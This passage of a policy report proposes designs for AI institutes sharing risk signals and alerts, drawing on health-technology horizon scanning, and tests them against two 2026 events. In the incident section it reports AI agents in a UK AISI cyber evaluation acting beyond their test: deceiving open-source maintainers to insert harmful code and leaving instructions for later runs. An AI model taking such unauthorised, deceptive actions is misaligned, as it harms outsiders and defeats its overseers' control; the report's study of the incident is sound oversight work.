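The most direct remedy is for institutes to make their lists before they see anyone else's. For one week each quarter, every member could list the signals it had found on a fixed topic and send the list to the network's secretariat before opening the shared register. Comparing the lists would show which members found signals that the others missed, and would provide the figures for capture–recapture. An institute that scans one day a week would spend four days a year on this. Members should still report anything urgent at once, even if that makes the comparison less reliable.

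For the other 48 weeks, the network needs provenance fields like those in the record the institutes would use for new signals. They take a few seconds per entry to fill in, and without them nobody can correct for copying. Each entry should name the signal's original source and anyone who passed it on. A box marked "found independently" isn't enough, because two analysts who had read the same newsletter would both tick it in good faith. Entries with an unknown origin shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

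Dividing the sources among the members reduces the common cause of shared misses. Japan's institute might read Japanese technical forums, France's might follow European cybersecurity agencies, and Kenya's might watch for fraud in East African languages. Each institute would then see less of the usual material and would probably miss a little more, but the group as a whole could miss much less. Suppose the common cause hides only 5 percent of signals instead of 20, while each institute misses 30 percent of the rest. A single institute's misses rise from 30 to 33.5 percent, but the signals that all five miss fall from 20 percent to about 5.

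Giving each source only one reader creates a new weakness, because that reader may fall ill or lose interest. Two readers per source would be safer, and the work looks manageable. Health agencies scanned 110 websites in 2002. If ten institutes divided a list of that length and gave each site two readers, each institute would have 22 sites, which some agencies already managed alone in 2002. AI sources are more numerous and change faster, so the workload would be higher, but it should not be ten times higher.

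Institutes should also set aside time to reread a random sample of rejected signals, which is the only way to find errors that every model and every analyst makes. Suppose software rejects 2,000 items a month and a person rereads 100 of them at five minutes each, which takes just over a working day. If one rejected item in a hundred was important, the reader would find one on average and leave 19 undiscovered. If the reader finds nothing, as many as 3 percent of the rejected items, or 60 a month, could still be important. The sample is therefore more useful for estimating how many important items are missed than for recovering them. When the reader finds an important item, the institute should look for other rejected items of the same kind.

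An institute could apply the same principle to testing and use one test in twenty on something it ranked near the bottom. Most of these tests will find nothing, and a finance ministry may reasonably ask why it should pay for them. The institute will find it easier to defend a share fixed in advance than each odd choice separately.

Outside reviewers can notice assumptions that everyone inside the network holds, but only if they are independent of it. AHRQ's evaluation of its horizon scanning system, which was supposed to assess, among other things, how well the system identified important technologies, was not fully independent. According to the Federal Register, AHRQ conducted the evaluation through ECRI, which ran the system, and ECRI's subcontractor Mathematica. Mathematica's *Evaluation of the AHRQ Healthcare Horizon Scanning System* likewise describes ECRI as a partner in designing and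 carrying out the work. A contractor knows its own procedures best and can correct many faults in them, but it is badly placed to discover a source it has never considered and has little reason to look for one.

A reviewer of the AI Network should have a contract with the members and list signals before seeing the members' own list. Reviewing the public register this way creates no secrecy problem and might cost a few weeks' pay a year. Reviewing confidential findings would require clearance and the developers' consent, which would exclude many of the people with the most unusual views. Another evaluator who once worked at a large AI company will probably share the institutes' habits, but a bank fraud investigator or someone who maintains old industrial software may know about problems that no benchmark covers.

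### Why some methods must stay the same

Institutes cannot vary all their methods, because they need some in common to compare results. If Japan's institute reports that a model succeeds in 40 percent of attacks and Canada's reports 60 percent, a minister will want to know whether the model is better in Canada's test or whether Canada gave it more time. If the institutes used ten private methods, nobody could answer that question. The institutes would also find it hard to notice that a new model was more dangerous than the last one, which would be a serious blind spot too. UK AISI and the other members of the AI Network therefore have good reason to want evaluations that others can repeat.

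This reply is convincing for measurement, where scores must mean the same thing to be useful, but much less so for searching, where lists of signals are more useful when they come from different sources. Even capture–recapture needs both consistency and variety, since the lists must use the same definition of a signal but draw on different sources. Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues suggested something similar for EuroScan, a consistent approach to identification that each agency would supplement with relevant local sources. AI institutes should probably give local sources more weight than "supplement" implies.

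When testing a model, the institutes could first run the common procedure and report its score in the common format. Each evaluator could then spend some time, perhaps a fifth of the total, attacking the same model in any way that seemed promising, with other software if possible. These results would not be comparable with other evaluators' results, so the report should keep them out of the score. It should list them in an open field at the end of the template, along with anything else the evaluator saw that the template does not cover.

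## Getting alerts acted on and measuring accuracy

When AI institutes share an alert that a new model can break into a hospital's software, the hospital is safer only if somebody acts on it. In health care, alerts had their clearest effects where an organisation had to respond to them, and England's arrangement is the best documented.

### A customer that has to answer

The English scanning centre sends its notices to NICE, which makes a fixed series of decisions about each medicine, set out in a flowchart (NICE, 2014). The centre first submits a short form, and NICE puts the medicine on list A, B or C. Lists B and C are for medicines that are not a priority or fall outside NICE's remit. For a medicine on list A, NICE asks the centre for a full briefing, then agrees with the health ministry and NHS England on a draft of what the appraisal will cover. If NICE recommends the medicine, the health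 service normally has three months to comply (Khan et al.).

NICE cannot easily ignore a notice, because an agreement between the government and the drug industry requires it to appraise every new medicine and every significant new use of an old one. A late notice therefore tends to delay the appraisal. The volume is manageable, at about three topics a week between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE accepted 94 percent of these topics as priorities. By November 2021 it had published guidance on 70 of the 693 topics, and 419 others were at an earlier stage.

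This duty also gives the centre a date to aim for. In 2016–17 NICE got an average of 25.3 months' notice of new products, against a target of 20, and 17.1 months' notice of new uses, against a target of 15. Packer reports that 78 percent of the 158 audited topics met their targets, the best result in five years. In 2014–15, the worst year, the average notice of new uses fell to 14 months, which could be judged late only because the customer's work took a known length of time.

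### The Basque rules and the Canadian bulletins

The Basque system, SorTek, dates from 2000. Policy makers and clinicians in more than 20 specialties suggest technologies to it and check its reports. The Basque rules on controlled introduction allow an alert to lead to a monitored trial in a few hospitals even when the evidence is weak. Simpson and colleagues report evidence that the system affected how technologies spread in the region compared with other Spanish regions, but they give no figures.

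This procedure suits early warnings because nobody has to give a final verdict on weak evidence. Similarly, a ministry that plans to let an AI agent handle its email could respond to an alert about agents leaking information by limiting the agent to one office until the institutes finish their tests.

Canada's agency sent its bulletins to policy makers across the country, who seem to have valued them for keeping up with developments. But no authority had to reply, which helps explain why the agency found its influence hard to measure. Canada's drug agency now surveys its stakeholders every year about how often they use its services and how much they trust its work. The answers are useful, but readers who trust a bulletin may still not act on it.

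Counting readers has the same weakness. Annual visits to the English centre's website rose from 27,795 in 2012–13 to 64,868 in 2016–17, which could mean more influence or just a better position in search results. Packer's more demanding list of outcomes includes whether decision makers considered the information and whether it changed their decisions. She still describes the final effect on patients and health services as hard to measure.

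### Why some systems closed or gave way to others

Sweden's first national programme, SBU Alert, started in 1997. It assessed whatever new technologies clinicians, county councils and other authorities proposed, but the agency behind it never took on finding them itself. In the 2000s, more and more new medicines were for specialist care, with high prices and uncertain results, and the county councils had to pay for those that hospitals used. Stockholm County's drug committee therefore pushed for a scanning service, which was running by 2007. The four largest counties were collaborating on it by 2009, and it went national in 2010. According to *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden*, the service has been the first step in the national process for introducing medicines since 2015. A council of regional experts uses the service's reports to choose which medicines go through that process.

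Australia lost its system and is only starting to rebuild one. In 2003 it set up a scanning network with New Zealand for devices, diagnostics, surgical techniques and public health programmes. Confluence Health Consulting's *Australian Horizon Scanning* reports that the committees responsible no longer operate but doesn't explain why. It also finds little evidence that horizon scanning has had a meaningful impact on health systems anywhere, except in short-term budgeting and in planning the work of assessment agencies. In 2021 a parliamentary inquiry recommended a new scanning unit. Medicines Australia's *Medicines of Tomorrow* (2025) welcomed a research grant to design a framework but called it "only a first step". Medicines Australia has an interest in the outcome because it represents drug companies, which want faster access to the market, but rebuilding has clearly been slow.

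England's scanning work also changed hands in 2017, but the notices to NICE continued. NICE needed them for its appraisals, so the government would have found it hard to close the centre without replacing it. The Swedish system likewise became secure once a national decision depended on it. These cases suggest that a committed customer helps a scanning system survive, but they can't prove it, because public accounts of the Australian and American closures rarely give the reasons.

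### The four possible outcomes

To measure accuracy, researchers have borrowed a method from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. They sort technologies by whether the system flagged them and whether they later proved important. Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *Did we see it coming?*, did this for Sweden, using all 253 new medicines in applications that the European regulator processed between 2010 and 2015. They judged a medicine's economic impact by its national sales in the second year after authorisation. Their totals and percentages give these counts:

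| | Substantial economic impact | No substantial impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

Sensitivity is the share of important developments that the system had flagged, here 16 of 21, or 76 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged developments that proved important, here 16 of 71, or 23 percent.

Sales are a fairly independent measure, because the scanners did not decide which medicines sold well. But they had also flagged medicines for other reasons, such as safety and ethical questions. A cheap medicine that greatly helped a few hundred patients would count as one of the 55 false alarms, so the 23 percent figure probably understates how useful the system was.

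### How accurate the English centre was

Researchers have tested the English centre against three yardsticks.

| System | What counted as important | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2004 study | Experts' opinion three to five years later | 71% | 14% |
| England, ten-year study | NICE appraised the drug | 92% | 39% overall |
| England, ten-year study | The drug was in EuroScan's database | 89% | 39% overall |
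| Sweden | High sales in the second year | 76% | 23% |

The earlier study, *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004), was small. The 95 percent range for its sensitivity runs from 36 to 92 percent, about what one would expect if only seven technologies had proved important and the centre had flagged five of them. *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) had far more data, all of it on drugs. It had no direct record of which drugs had proved important, so it used the NICE and EuroScan lists as substitutes.

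The 60 percent "false positive rate" reported for England's centre is the share of its alerts that proved unimportant, or roughly 100 percent minus the positive predictive value. In diagnostic testing, the term usually means the share of all unimportant items that the test flags. The two rates can differ widely. In Sweden, 77 percent of alerts concerned medicines without a substantial economic impact, but the system flagged only 24 percent of all such medicines (55 of 232). Calculating the usual rate for England would require a count of the unimportant drugs the centre rightly ignored.

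The sensitivity figures may overstate the centre's performance, because the centre had supplied entries to both lists. Suppose 100 important drugs appeared and the centre flagged 80 of them, of which NICE appraised 70. Of the 20 drugs the centre missed, NICE heard about only six from other sources and appraised them. The appraisal list then contains 76 important drugs, 70 of which the centre had flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 92 percent when it was 80 percent. The calculation omits the 14 drugs that neither organisation noticed.

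The positive predictive value, by contrast, may understate the centre's accuracy. If a company abandons a drug after the centre has given notice of it, the drug never gets an appraisal and looks like a false alarm, although the notice was reasonable at the time.

Packer, Fung and Stevens concluded that the centre could tighten its filtration criteria to save work. They also wanted future evaluations to include some external review and to find out how much accuracy the funders and customers needed. Later evaluators have used other measures. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared the technologies a Singaporean agency had assessed in depth with the Canadian agency's top ten health technology trends for 2022. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight years of a Spanish programme's records, including full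 assessments, to see whether the programme had found the disruptive technologies. A foreign list is a more independent check than a programme's own records, but ten trends are a small sample.

### What IHSI chose to measure

IHSI's members pay for it with public money and want to know what they get in return. Researchers therefore collected interviews or written answers from all nine member countries and settled on nine performance indicators.

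| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of members | How many countries belong to IHSI |
| Place in national procedures | How many members have made IHSI a formal step in their assessments |
| Data completeness | Share of medicines with a complete record 18 months before the main trial should end |
| Data timeliness | Time between completing the record and the expected end of that trial |
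| Database coverage | Share of newly approved medicines and uses in Europe that the database includes |
| Accuracy for disruptive medicines | Share of medicines rated high-impact that proved disruptive |
| Accuracy for non-disruptive medicines | Share of medicines rated lower that proved not to be disruptive |
| Use in preparation | Whether health systems used the High Impact Reports to prepare |
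| Use in price negotiations | Whether negotiators used the reports |

In November 2023, 18 people at a meeting of IHSI's executive committee ranked the indicators, each giving nine points to their first choice. Accuracy for disruptive medicines came first with 111 points out of a possible 162, followed by timeliness with 88 and completeness with 86. The number of member countries got 37 points, and accuracy for non-disruptive medicines came last with 36.

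The committee's top-ranked indicator is a positive predictive value, which a cautious panel can raise by flagging only the most obvious medicines. The only indicator that would directly reveal medicines the experts had wrongly dismissed came last. Coverage wouldn't reveal them, since a medicine can be in the database and still get too low a score. The ranking is understandable, because governments see the false alarms they paid for and may never connect an unpleasant surprise with a low score from years before. AI institutes should still give equal weight to the accuracy of their alerts and the accuracy of their dismissals, because a single missed danger could do more harm than many wasted reviews.

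The researchers dropped three other indicators: how soon patients could get a medicine, how many medicines had restricted availability, and whether list prices fell. Some members had pointed out that companies' launch plans affect when a medicine becomes available, and that prices in one country often depend on prices elsewhere. An AI network should likewise not assume that it is responsible for every quiet year or every attack.

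### When a good warning looks wrong

IHSI's accuracy indicators depend on reassessing medicines after launch. A medicine that experts expected to be highly disruptive might cause little trouble because governments used the warning to negotiate a lower price and train staff. The records would then show the forecast as an error. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues raised this problem in 2004, noting that early warning systems exist partly to control how technologies spread and so may reduce the impact they predict.

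The researchers who designed IHSI's indicators suggest interviewing the reports' users to find out whether they had prepared. This helps, but officials may exaggerate how much difference their preparations made. Comparing their results with those of places that did nothing, like the Basque comparison with other regions, would give stronger evidence. The comparison works only if the places are otherwise similar and the benefits do not spread between them. With AI, the benefits will often spread, because a software company that fixes a flaw after a warning from Japan usually sends the fix to its customers in Kenya too.

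Acting on an alert can make its prediction false. AI institutes can avoid part of this problem by predicting capabilities separately from harm. If hospitals install their updates, the prediction "Hospitals will suffer attacks by June" becomes false, but the updates don't affect the prediction "A downloadable model will be able to carry out this attack on the old software by June", which an institute can test on a copy of that software. The capability prediction may also fail if the developer withholds the model's weights because of the alert, so the record should include any such action.

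### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Serious dangers are rare among the signals an institute receives, which limits how accurate its alerts can be. Suppose 1,000 signals arrive in a year and 20 are serious, and the network flags 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
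| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts concern real dangers, a positive predictive value of 27 percent. A minister who received them all would be right to think that most were false, even though the network missed only two dangers and set aside 95 percent of the harmless signals.

| Change to the example | Alerts | Real ones | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 18 | 27% |
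| The network catches all 20 serious signals | 69 | 20 | 29% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the rest instead of 5% | 28 | 18 | 64% |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 signals are serious | 54 | 4 or 5 | 8% |

Catching more of the serious signals barely changes the positive predictive value, while reducing false flags more than doubles it. The last line shows why comparing networks by this value alone is misleading, since an equally skilled network could look three times worse in a year with fewer serious signals.

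The most practical way to reduce false alarms is to have a second team check each signal before anyone sends an alert. If that team retests the 67 flagged signals, confirms 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the others, about 21 alerts remain, of which 16 are real. The retest also misses two more real dangers, making four in all. This calculation assumes that the second team does not repeat the first one's mistakes. The two dangers that the retest dismissed should stay on the tracking list in case later results support them.

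Disease surveillance screens alerts in stages to find rare cases. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* covers an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. The system received 195,601 alerts. Responders validated 30,728 of them as suspected cases, and 801 of those proved to be Ebola. That is one in 244 of all alerts and one in 38 of those that passed the first check. Screening so many alerts can still be worthwhile when a missed patient may infect many others and the first check is quick. For AI signals, a half-day test could serve as the first check, and only signals that pass it would go on to expensive, realistic simulations.

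### Who should have to answer an AI alert

AI institutes can test a model, but they usually can't order a hospital to disconnect a computer or a company to change its product. The AI Network's guidance is about testing and obliges nobody to answer an alert, so each government would have to create that duty itself. It could name the recipients in advance, for example like this:

| Alert | Who has to answer | First reply due |
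|---|---|---|
| A model can attack widely used software | The national cybersecurity agency | Within 2 days |
| A model's safeguards fail | The developer and, in the EU, the AI Office | Within 2 days |
| A model gives useful help with biological weapons | The office responsible for biosecurity | Within 5 days |
| A new kind of risk that belongs to nobody | A named official in the head of government's office | Within 10 days |

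The last line matters because a customer that is required to reply also influences what a scanning service looks for. NICE wanted alerts about drugs, and drugs came to dominate the English centre's work. If only the cybersecurity agency had to reply, analysts would soon learn that alerts about fraud or emotional dependence on chatbots were not acted on, and might stop writing them.

An agency that receives an alert should be required to answer it, but not to agree with it. NICE can put a medicine on list B, and a cybersecurity agency should likewise be free to decide that an alert isn't worth acting on. In its reply, the agency would say what it will do and by when, why it will do nothing, or what further evidence it needs. If the evidence is weak, it could choose a cheap and reversible measure, as the Basque health service does. If the agency doesn't reply by the deadline, the institute's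 head should telephone the agency's head the next day, and the network should record the missed deadline.

Developers are the hardest recipients to require a reply from. Outside the EU, most institutes would have to write the requirement into their voluntary testing agreements, which a company could refuse to sign. A company that already lets the institute test its models would probably accept a modest duty to reply within two days. An open-weight developer that has no agreement with any institute would have no such duty, so the cybersecurity agency has to act alone.

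Recipients could probably find the staff to answer the 67 alerts in the example, even with most of them false. NICE handled more than twice as many topics, about 150 a year, and each led to far more work than a written reply. A second check would cut the alerts to about 21, split among several recipients. If an agency still could not answer its share, that would itself be a serious finding.

### Dated predictions and outside review

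A vague alert can never be wrong. "Open-weight models may soon pose greater cyber risks" will seem true whatever happens. A testable version might read: "By 30 April 2027, a model that anyone can download will complete the Zero Energy attack in at least one of ten attempts. Probability: 60 percent." (Zero Energy is the well-defended simulated network that only the best closed models have solved. The probability is invented.)

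One such prediction proves little, because an event with a 60 percent chance often fails to happen. After 20 or 30 of them, the network can check whether events to which it gave a 60 percent chance happened about 60 percent of the time. It can also score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25 every time, so a network that averages above 0.25 has added nothing.

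These scores cover only the dangers that somebody thought to predict. To find the missed ones, an outside reviewer should list the year's serious developments 12 months later, using incident reports, software fixes and later tests. The reviewer should make this list before looking at the network's alerts, and the English experience is a good reason to keep those alerts out of it. The reviewer can then fill in all four cells of the table, using a sample of the rejected signals for the bottom row. Estimates from the overlap between members' separate lists would be a useful cross-check.

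The members should hire the accuracy reviewer themselves. When ECRI won the American federal contract in 2010, its chief executive said it was "contractually committed to an independent look back" at its accuracy, according to Healthcare IT News' *Government to identify new technologies targeting 14 health conditions*. But AHRQ then commissioned the evaluation through ECRI.

The members also need to agree beforehand on what counts as serious, or they will be tempted to choose the definition that makes the year's results look best. A single review will not measure accuracy very precisely. If the network caught 18 of 20 serious dangers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. Several years of results would narrow the range, although the models and the institutes' methods will have changed by then.

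Before the first review, the network should ask each recipient how many false alerts it would tolerate for each real one. A cybersecurity agency that can check an alert in an afternoon might accept ten, which means a positive predictive value of 9 percent. A ministry that would have to shut down a public service for each alert might accept only one, so it would need a value of at least 50 percent. The network could then send the agency all 67 alerts in the example and the ministry only those that pass the second check.

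## Two events of 2026 as tests of the design

Two findings from the second half of 2026 provide real cases for testing the tiered record. In July, UK AISI discovered that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people, and about a week later it published most of what it knew. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and have kept nearly everything about the weaknesses secret. Despite their public silence, the AI institutes may have discussed either finding with each other privately.

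### From the alarm to the incident report

In July UK AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test how well agents can carry out cyber-attacks. It tested seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the evaluators gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, both common choices among evaluators.

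On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and spent the following days reading what the agents had done. Across 10 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Most were part of one sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

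| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act outside the test | A maintainer of the project, who refused the code |
| 28 July | The security team raises the alarm | UK AISI's own staff |
| By 4 August | UK AISI contacts those affected | GitHub (where programmers share code), the GitHub users involved and other affected parties |
| 4 August | Incident report and technical report | Everyone |
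| 28 September | Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Everyone |
| 1 October | Changes to the security of its evaluations | Everyone |
| 23 October | Investigation of why Mythos 5 did it | Everyone |

Noqta, a technology site, gives the publication date as 4 August, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the technical report the next day. By then UK AISI was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the causes and discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. UK AISI has not disclosed exactly when it told each organisation.

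It names no other AI institute among those it informed. A private call to at least Washington seems quite likely, because the British and American teams had published their assessment of Kimi K3 only five days before the alarm. The AI Network had also just met in Seoul, where its members chose agents as their next subject.

The maintainer publicly objected to the code before the institute knew anything was wrong, since the agent was still running and reacted to the objection. But the maintainer had no reason to connect a suspicious contribution with a government test in London. A form for reporting odd behaviour by AI agents, like the suggestion forms some health agencies offer, might have alerted an institute a little sooner.

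### What a record on 28 July would have changed

UK AISI could have opened a record on the day of the alarm and added to it as staff read the logs. The scores and instructions below are hypothetical.

| Tier | Entry | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents. Recorded 28 July 2026. Contact: UK AISI's duty officer. Expires 28 August. | Staff at all ten institutes |
| 2 | Severity 2 of 3, strength of evidence 2 of 3. Action: pause agent tests that have open internet access, and check this month's outgoing traffic from test machines. | Two named people at each institute |
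| 3 | 28 July: at least one agent acted against a real software project, with internet access open and filters off. 4 August: 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions, two models. | Evaluators who run similar tests, probably including those in the United States and Japan |
| 4 | Full logs, prompts, false accounts, and the names of the people whom the agents approached | Investigators whom UK AISI approves by name; the two developers, for their own models |

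Because UK AISI published so quickly, the record would have given the other institutes only about seven days' advantage. Those days could still have mattered to an institute running Mythos 5 with the same settings. Nine of UK AISI's 43 runs with that model contained unauthorised actions, so a partner that made 20 runs in the same week might have expected about four such runs. The estimate is rough because the runs were not independent, as one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Few institutes could have obtained the model without its filters. But checking the outgoing traffic would have taken perhaps an afternoon, and a partner might have discovered an unnoticed attempt in its own runs. UK AISI began auditing its past evaluations for this reason.

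The later findings took much longer to reach anyone outside. On 28 September, 62 days after the alarm, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are a safer way to study this behaviour because they involve no real maintainers. If the institute had shared its simulations with partners in early September, another member could have used them to test open-weight models.

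Members could protect their own tests before October by following the incident report's advice to justify internet access each time, watch tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. The October publications covered the changes UK AISI had made and the reasons for the model's behaviour. A register would have linked all of these to the first record, so an analyst in Nairobi would not have had to find four publications separately over three months.

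Information passing the other way, from the developers to UK AISI, might have helped more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* notes that both companies had recently revealed incidents in which their agents reached the open internet during tests. It is unclear whether the institute had usable details of these incidents before 25 July. UK AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. With a record of the developers' incidents and a duty to respond to it, somebody would have had to review that access.

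Early sharing also carried some risk. On 28 July the institute could not yet tell how far the agents had gone, and an alert to nine governments might have interrupted safe tests. If the record had leaked, attackers could have copied or reused what the agents had left behind before GitHub removed it. Tier 4 raises a problem that the hospital example did not, because it names private people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Even approved readers should get a version without those names, unless they need to contact someone.

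The incident also exposes a weakness in originator control. UK AISI, which supplied this information, was reporting its own mistake, so it had an obvious reason to delay or to describe the incident vaguely. It was unusually open, but a network can't count on that from ten institutes. An institute should have to post tiers 1 and 2 within a day when its own test affects outsiders, and a second member should review any request to restrict tier 3.

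### Weaknesses that the finders would not name

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

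The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic's cryptography research has been paused since October and Google's since November, both at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). If the NSA asked for the pause because of the discovery, American officials knew about it for at least a month before they warned the public. But the NSA may have asked as a precaution, before anyone had found much.

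On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cyber offices publicly warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Eight technology companies supported the move the same day, though we can't tell from this how much each of them knew.

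Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

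A register entry would have needed more detail about provenance. Two companies found weaknesses separately, but their statement does not make clear whether they found the same one. Whitehouse's confirmation could mean that British cryptographers had checked the mathematics, or only that they trusted the Americans who had. Depending on the answers, a reader in Tokyo should count one, two or three independent pieces of evidence. The US government received both companies' reports and could compare them directly, so it did not need the private matching described earlier.

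The tiered record might have looked like this, with the public evidence about its readers alongside.

| Tier | Likely entry | Who had this information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cryptography. Contact: a US security official. | The US government soon after the discovery; the NCSC by 3 December; the public from 2 December |
| 2 | Severity 3 of 3. Action: move to post-quantum cryptography sooner, critical systems first. | The same |
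| 3 | The affected algorithms, the cost of an attack, and whether it needs a quantum computer | The companies and, presumably, the US government; perhaps the NCSC and Cloudflare |
| 4 | The methods | A restricted group at the companies; presumably some US officials |

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, is in the third row because *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that its chief executive said the company had received a briefing. No public source shows whether UK AISI or the US AI institute had received any tier before the announcement. Under the design, two people at every member institute would have read tier 2. Only the British and American members would have had much chance of receiving tier 3, and the originator would probably have refused to share tier 4 with any institute.

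### What two months might have been worth

If the US government had opened this record in early October, the two months would have been a small part of the years that large organisations need to move to new cryptography. After the discovery, the NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for organisations to move their highest-priority systems. A US order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the whole move. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

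Governments would have benefited most in their purchasing. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the NSA's warning that buyers who ignore quantum resistance may later need costly replacement hardware. If a ministry had read tier 2 before ordering ten years' worth of payment terminals in November, it could have added one requirement to the contract, for quantum resistance. Earlier protection also limits what an adversary can collect now and decrypt later, even if nobody can yet carry out the attack.

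The security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of certificate key on 15 March 2027, and that Cloudflare has moved its own target from 2029 to 2027. Websites that depend on such a key had about 14 weeks from the newsletter's publication to replace it. A government notified in October could have listed its affected sites before Google chose the date.

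However, an early record would have been extremely tempting to leak. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose in the week of the warnings. Anyone who knew in October could therefore have made a great deal of money. The design opens tier 1 to all staff. If the ten institutes employed 500 people, and each had the same invented 1 percent chance of leaking in a year as in the earlier calculation, the chance of a leak in two months would be about 57 percent. With only the 20 named readers of tier 2, it would be about 3 percent. An originator should therefore be able to limit tier 1 to those 20 people when the mere existence of a finding could move markets or guide attackers.

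The December warnings also show that the compulsory action in tier 2 can reveal the secret in tier 3. The NSA told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic-curve methods that needs no quantum computer. He may be wrong, since the guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and none of them is currently approved for the most sensitive government systems, which is reason enough to remove them. But a precise instruction does help outsiders guess the secret, and making it as vague as "replace everything old" would leave operators not knowing where to start. The originator has to decide how precise to be, and should ask a cryptographer to try guessing the secret from the instruction before sending it out.

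Releasing too little information also caused trouble. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. When the government issued its warning two days later, readers could not tell whether it was about the same research. Someone who thought the new standards were failing might have postponed the move to them, which would have been the wrong decision. The NCSC clarified a day later that the two were unrelated. A register could have listed the secret finding under its own number, with a note that it was unrelated to the lattice work, so that officials did not have to guess. This would not have required naming an algorithm.

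Anthropic handled the lattice result much more openly. It showed its work to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it for everyone to examine. Independent experts soon judged that the attack was interesting but no danger to cryptography in use. Only the small group that was briefed can assess the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

### AI institutes or security agencies

Security agencies were a better channel than AI institutes for the details of the cryptographic weaknesses. They employ cryptographers, know who runs the most sensitive systems, and already had a classified connection between Washington and London. The British agency could confirm the discovery and calm the public within a day of the American announcement. An AI institute would have had to pass the matter to those agencies anyway, and each extra step would have let more people see the details.

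The main objection is that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. An agency that can read foreign messages because of a weakness has a reason to keep others from fixing it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody outside the agency can tell. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they are told, and he wants NIST, which sets civilian standards, to speak for the government. NIST, the parent body of the US AI institute, issued one short statement on 3 December that named no algorithm. The NSA did urge people to stop using old methods in this case, which is some evidence that it put protection first, at least by December.

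The dispute has since widened to include who may do the research. According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings from AI-assisted code-breaking, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks it is right for the government to decide "who sees what when". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts believe such controls would harm national security. In their joint statement, the companies likewise endorse the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

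These rules would also create a problem for the AI Network. Suppose UK AISI found a similar weakness while testing an unreleased American model. Under originator control, UK AISI would decide who else could know, but the developer might have to show the finding to the NSA first. Testing agreements should settle this conflict in advance, for example by letting both governments learn of the finding on the same day.

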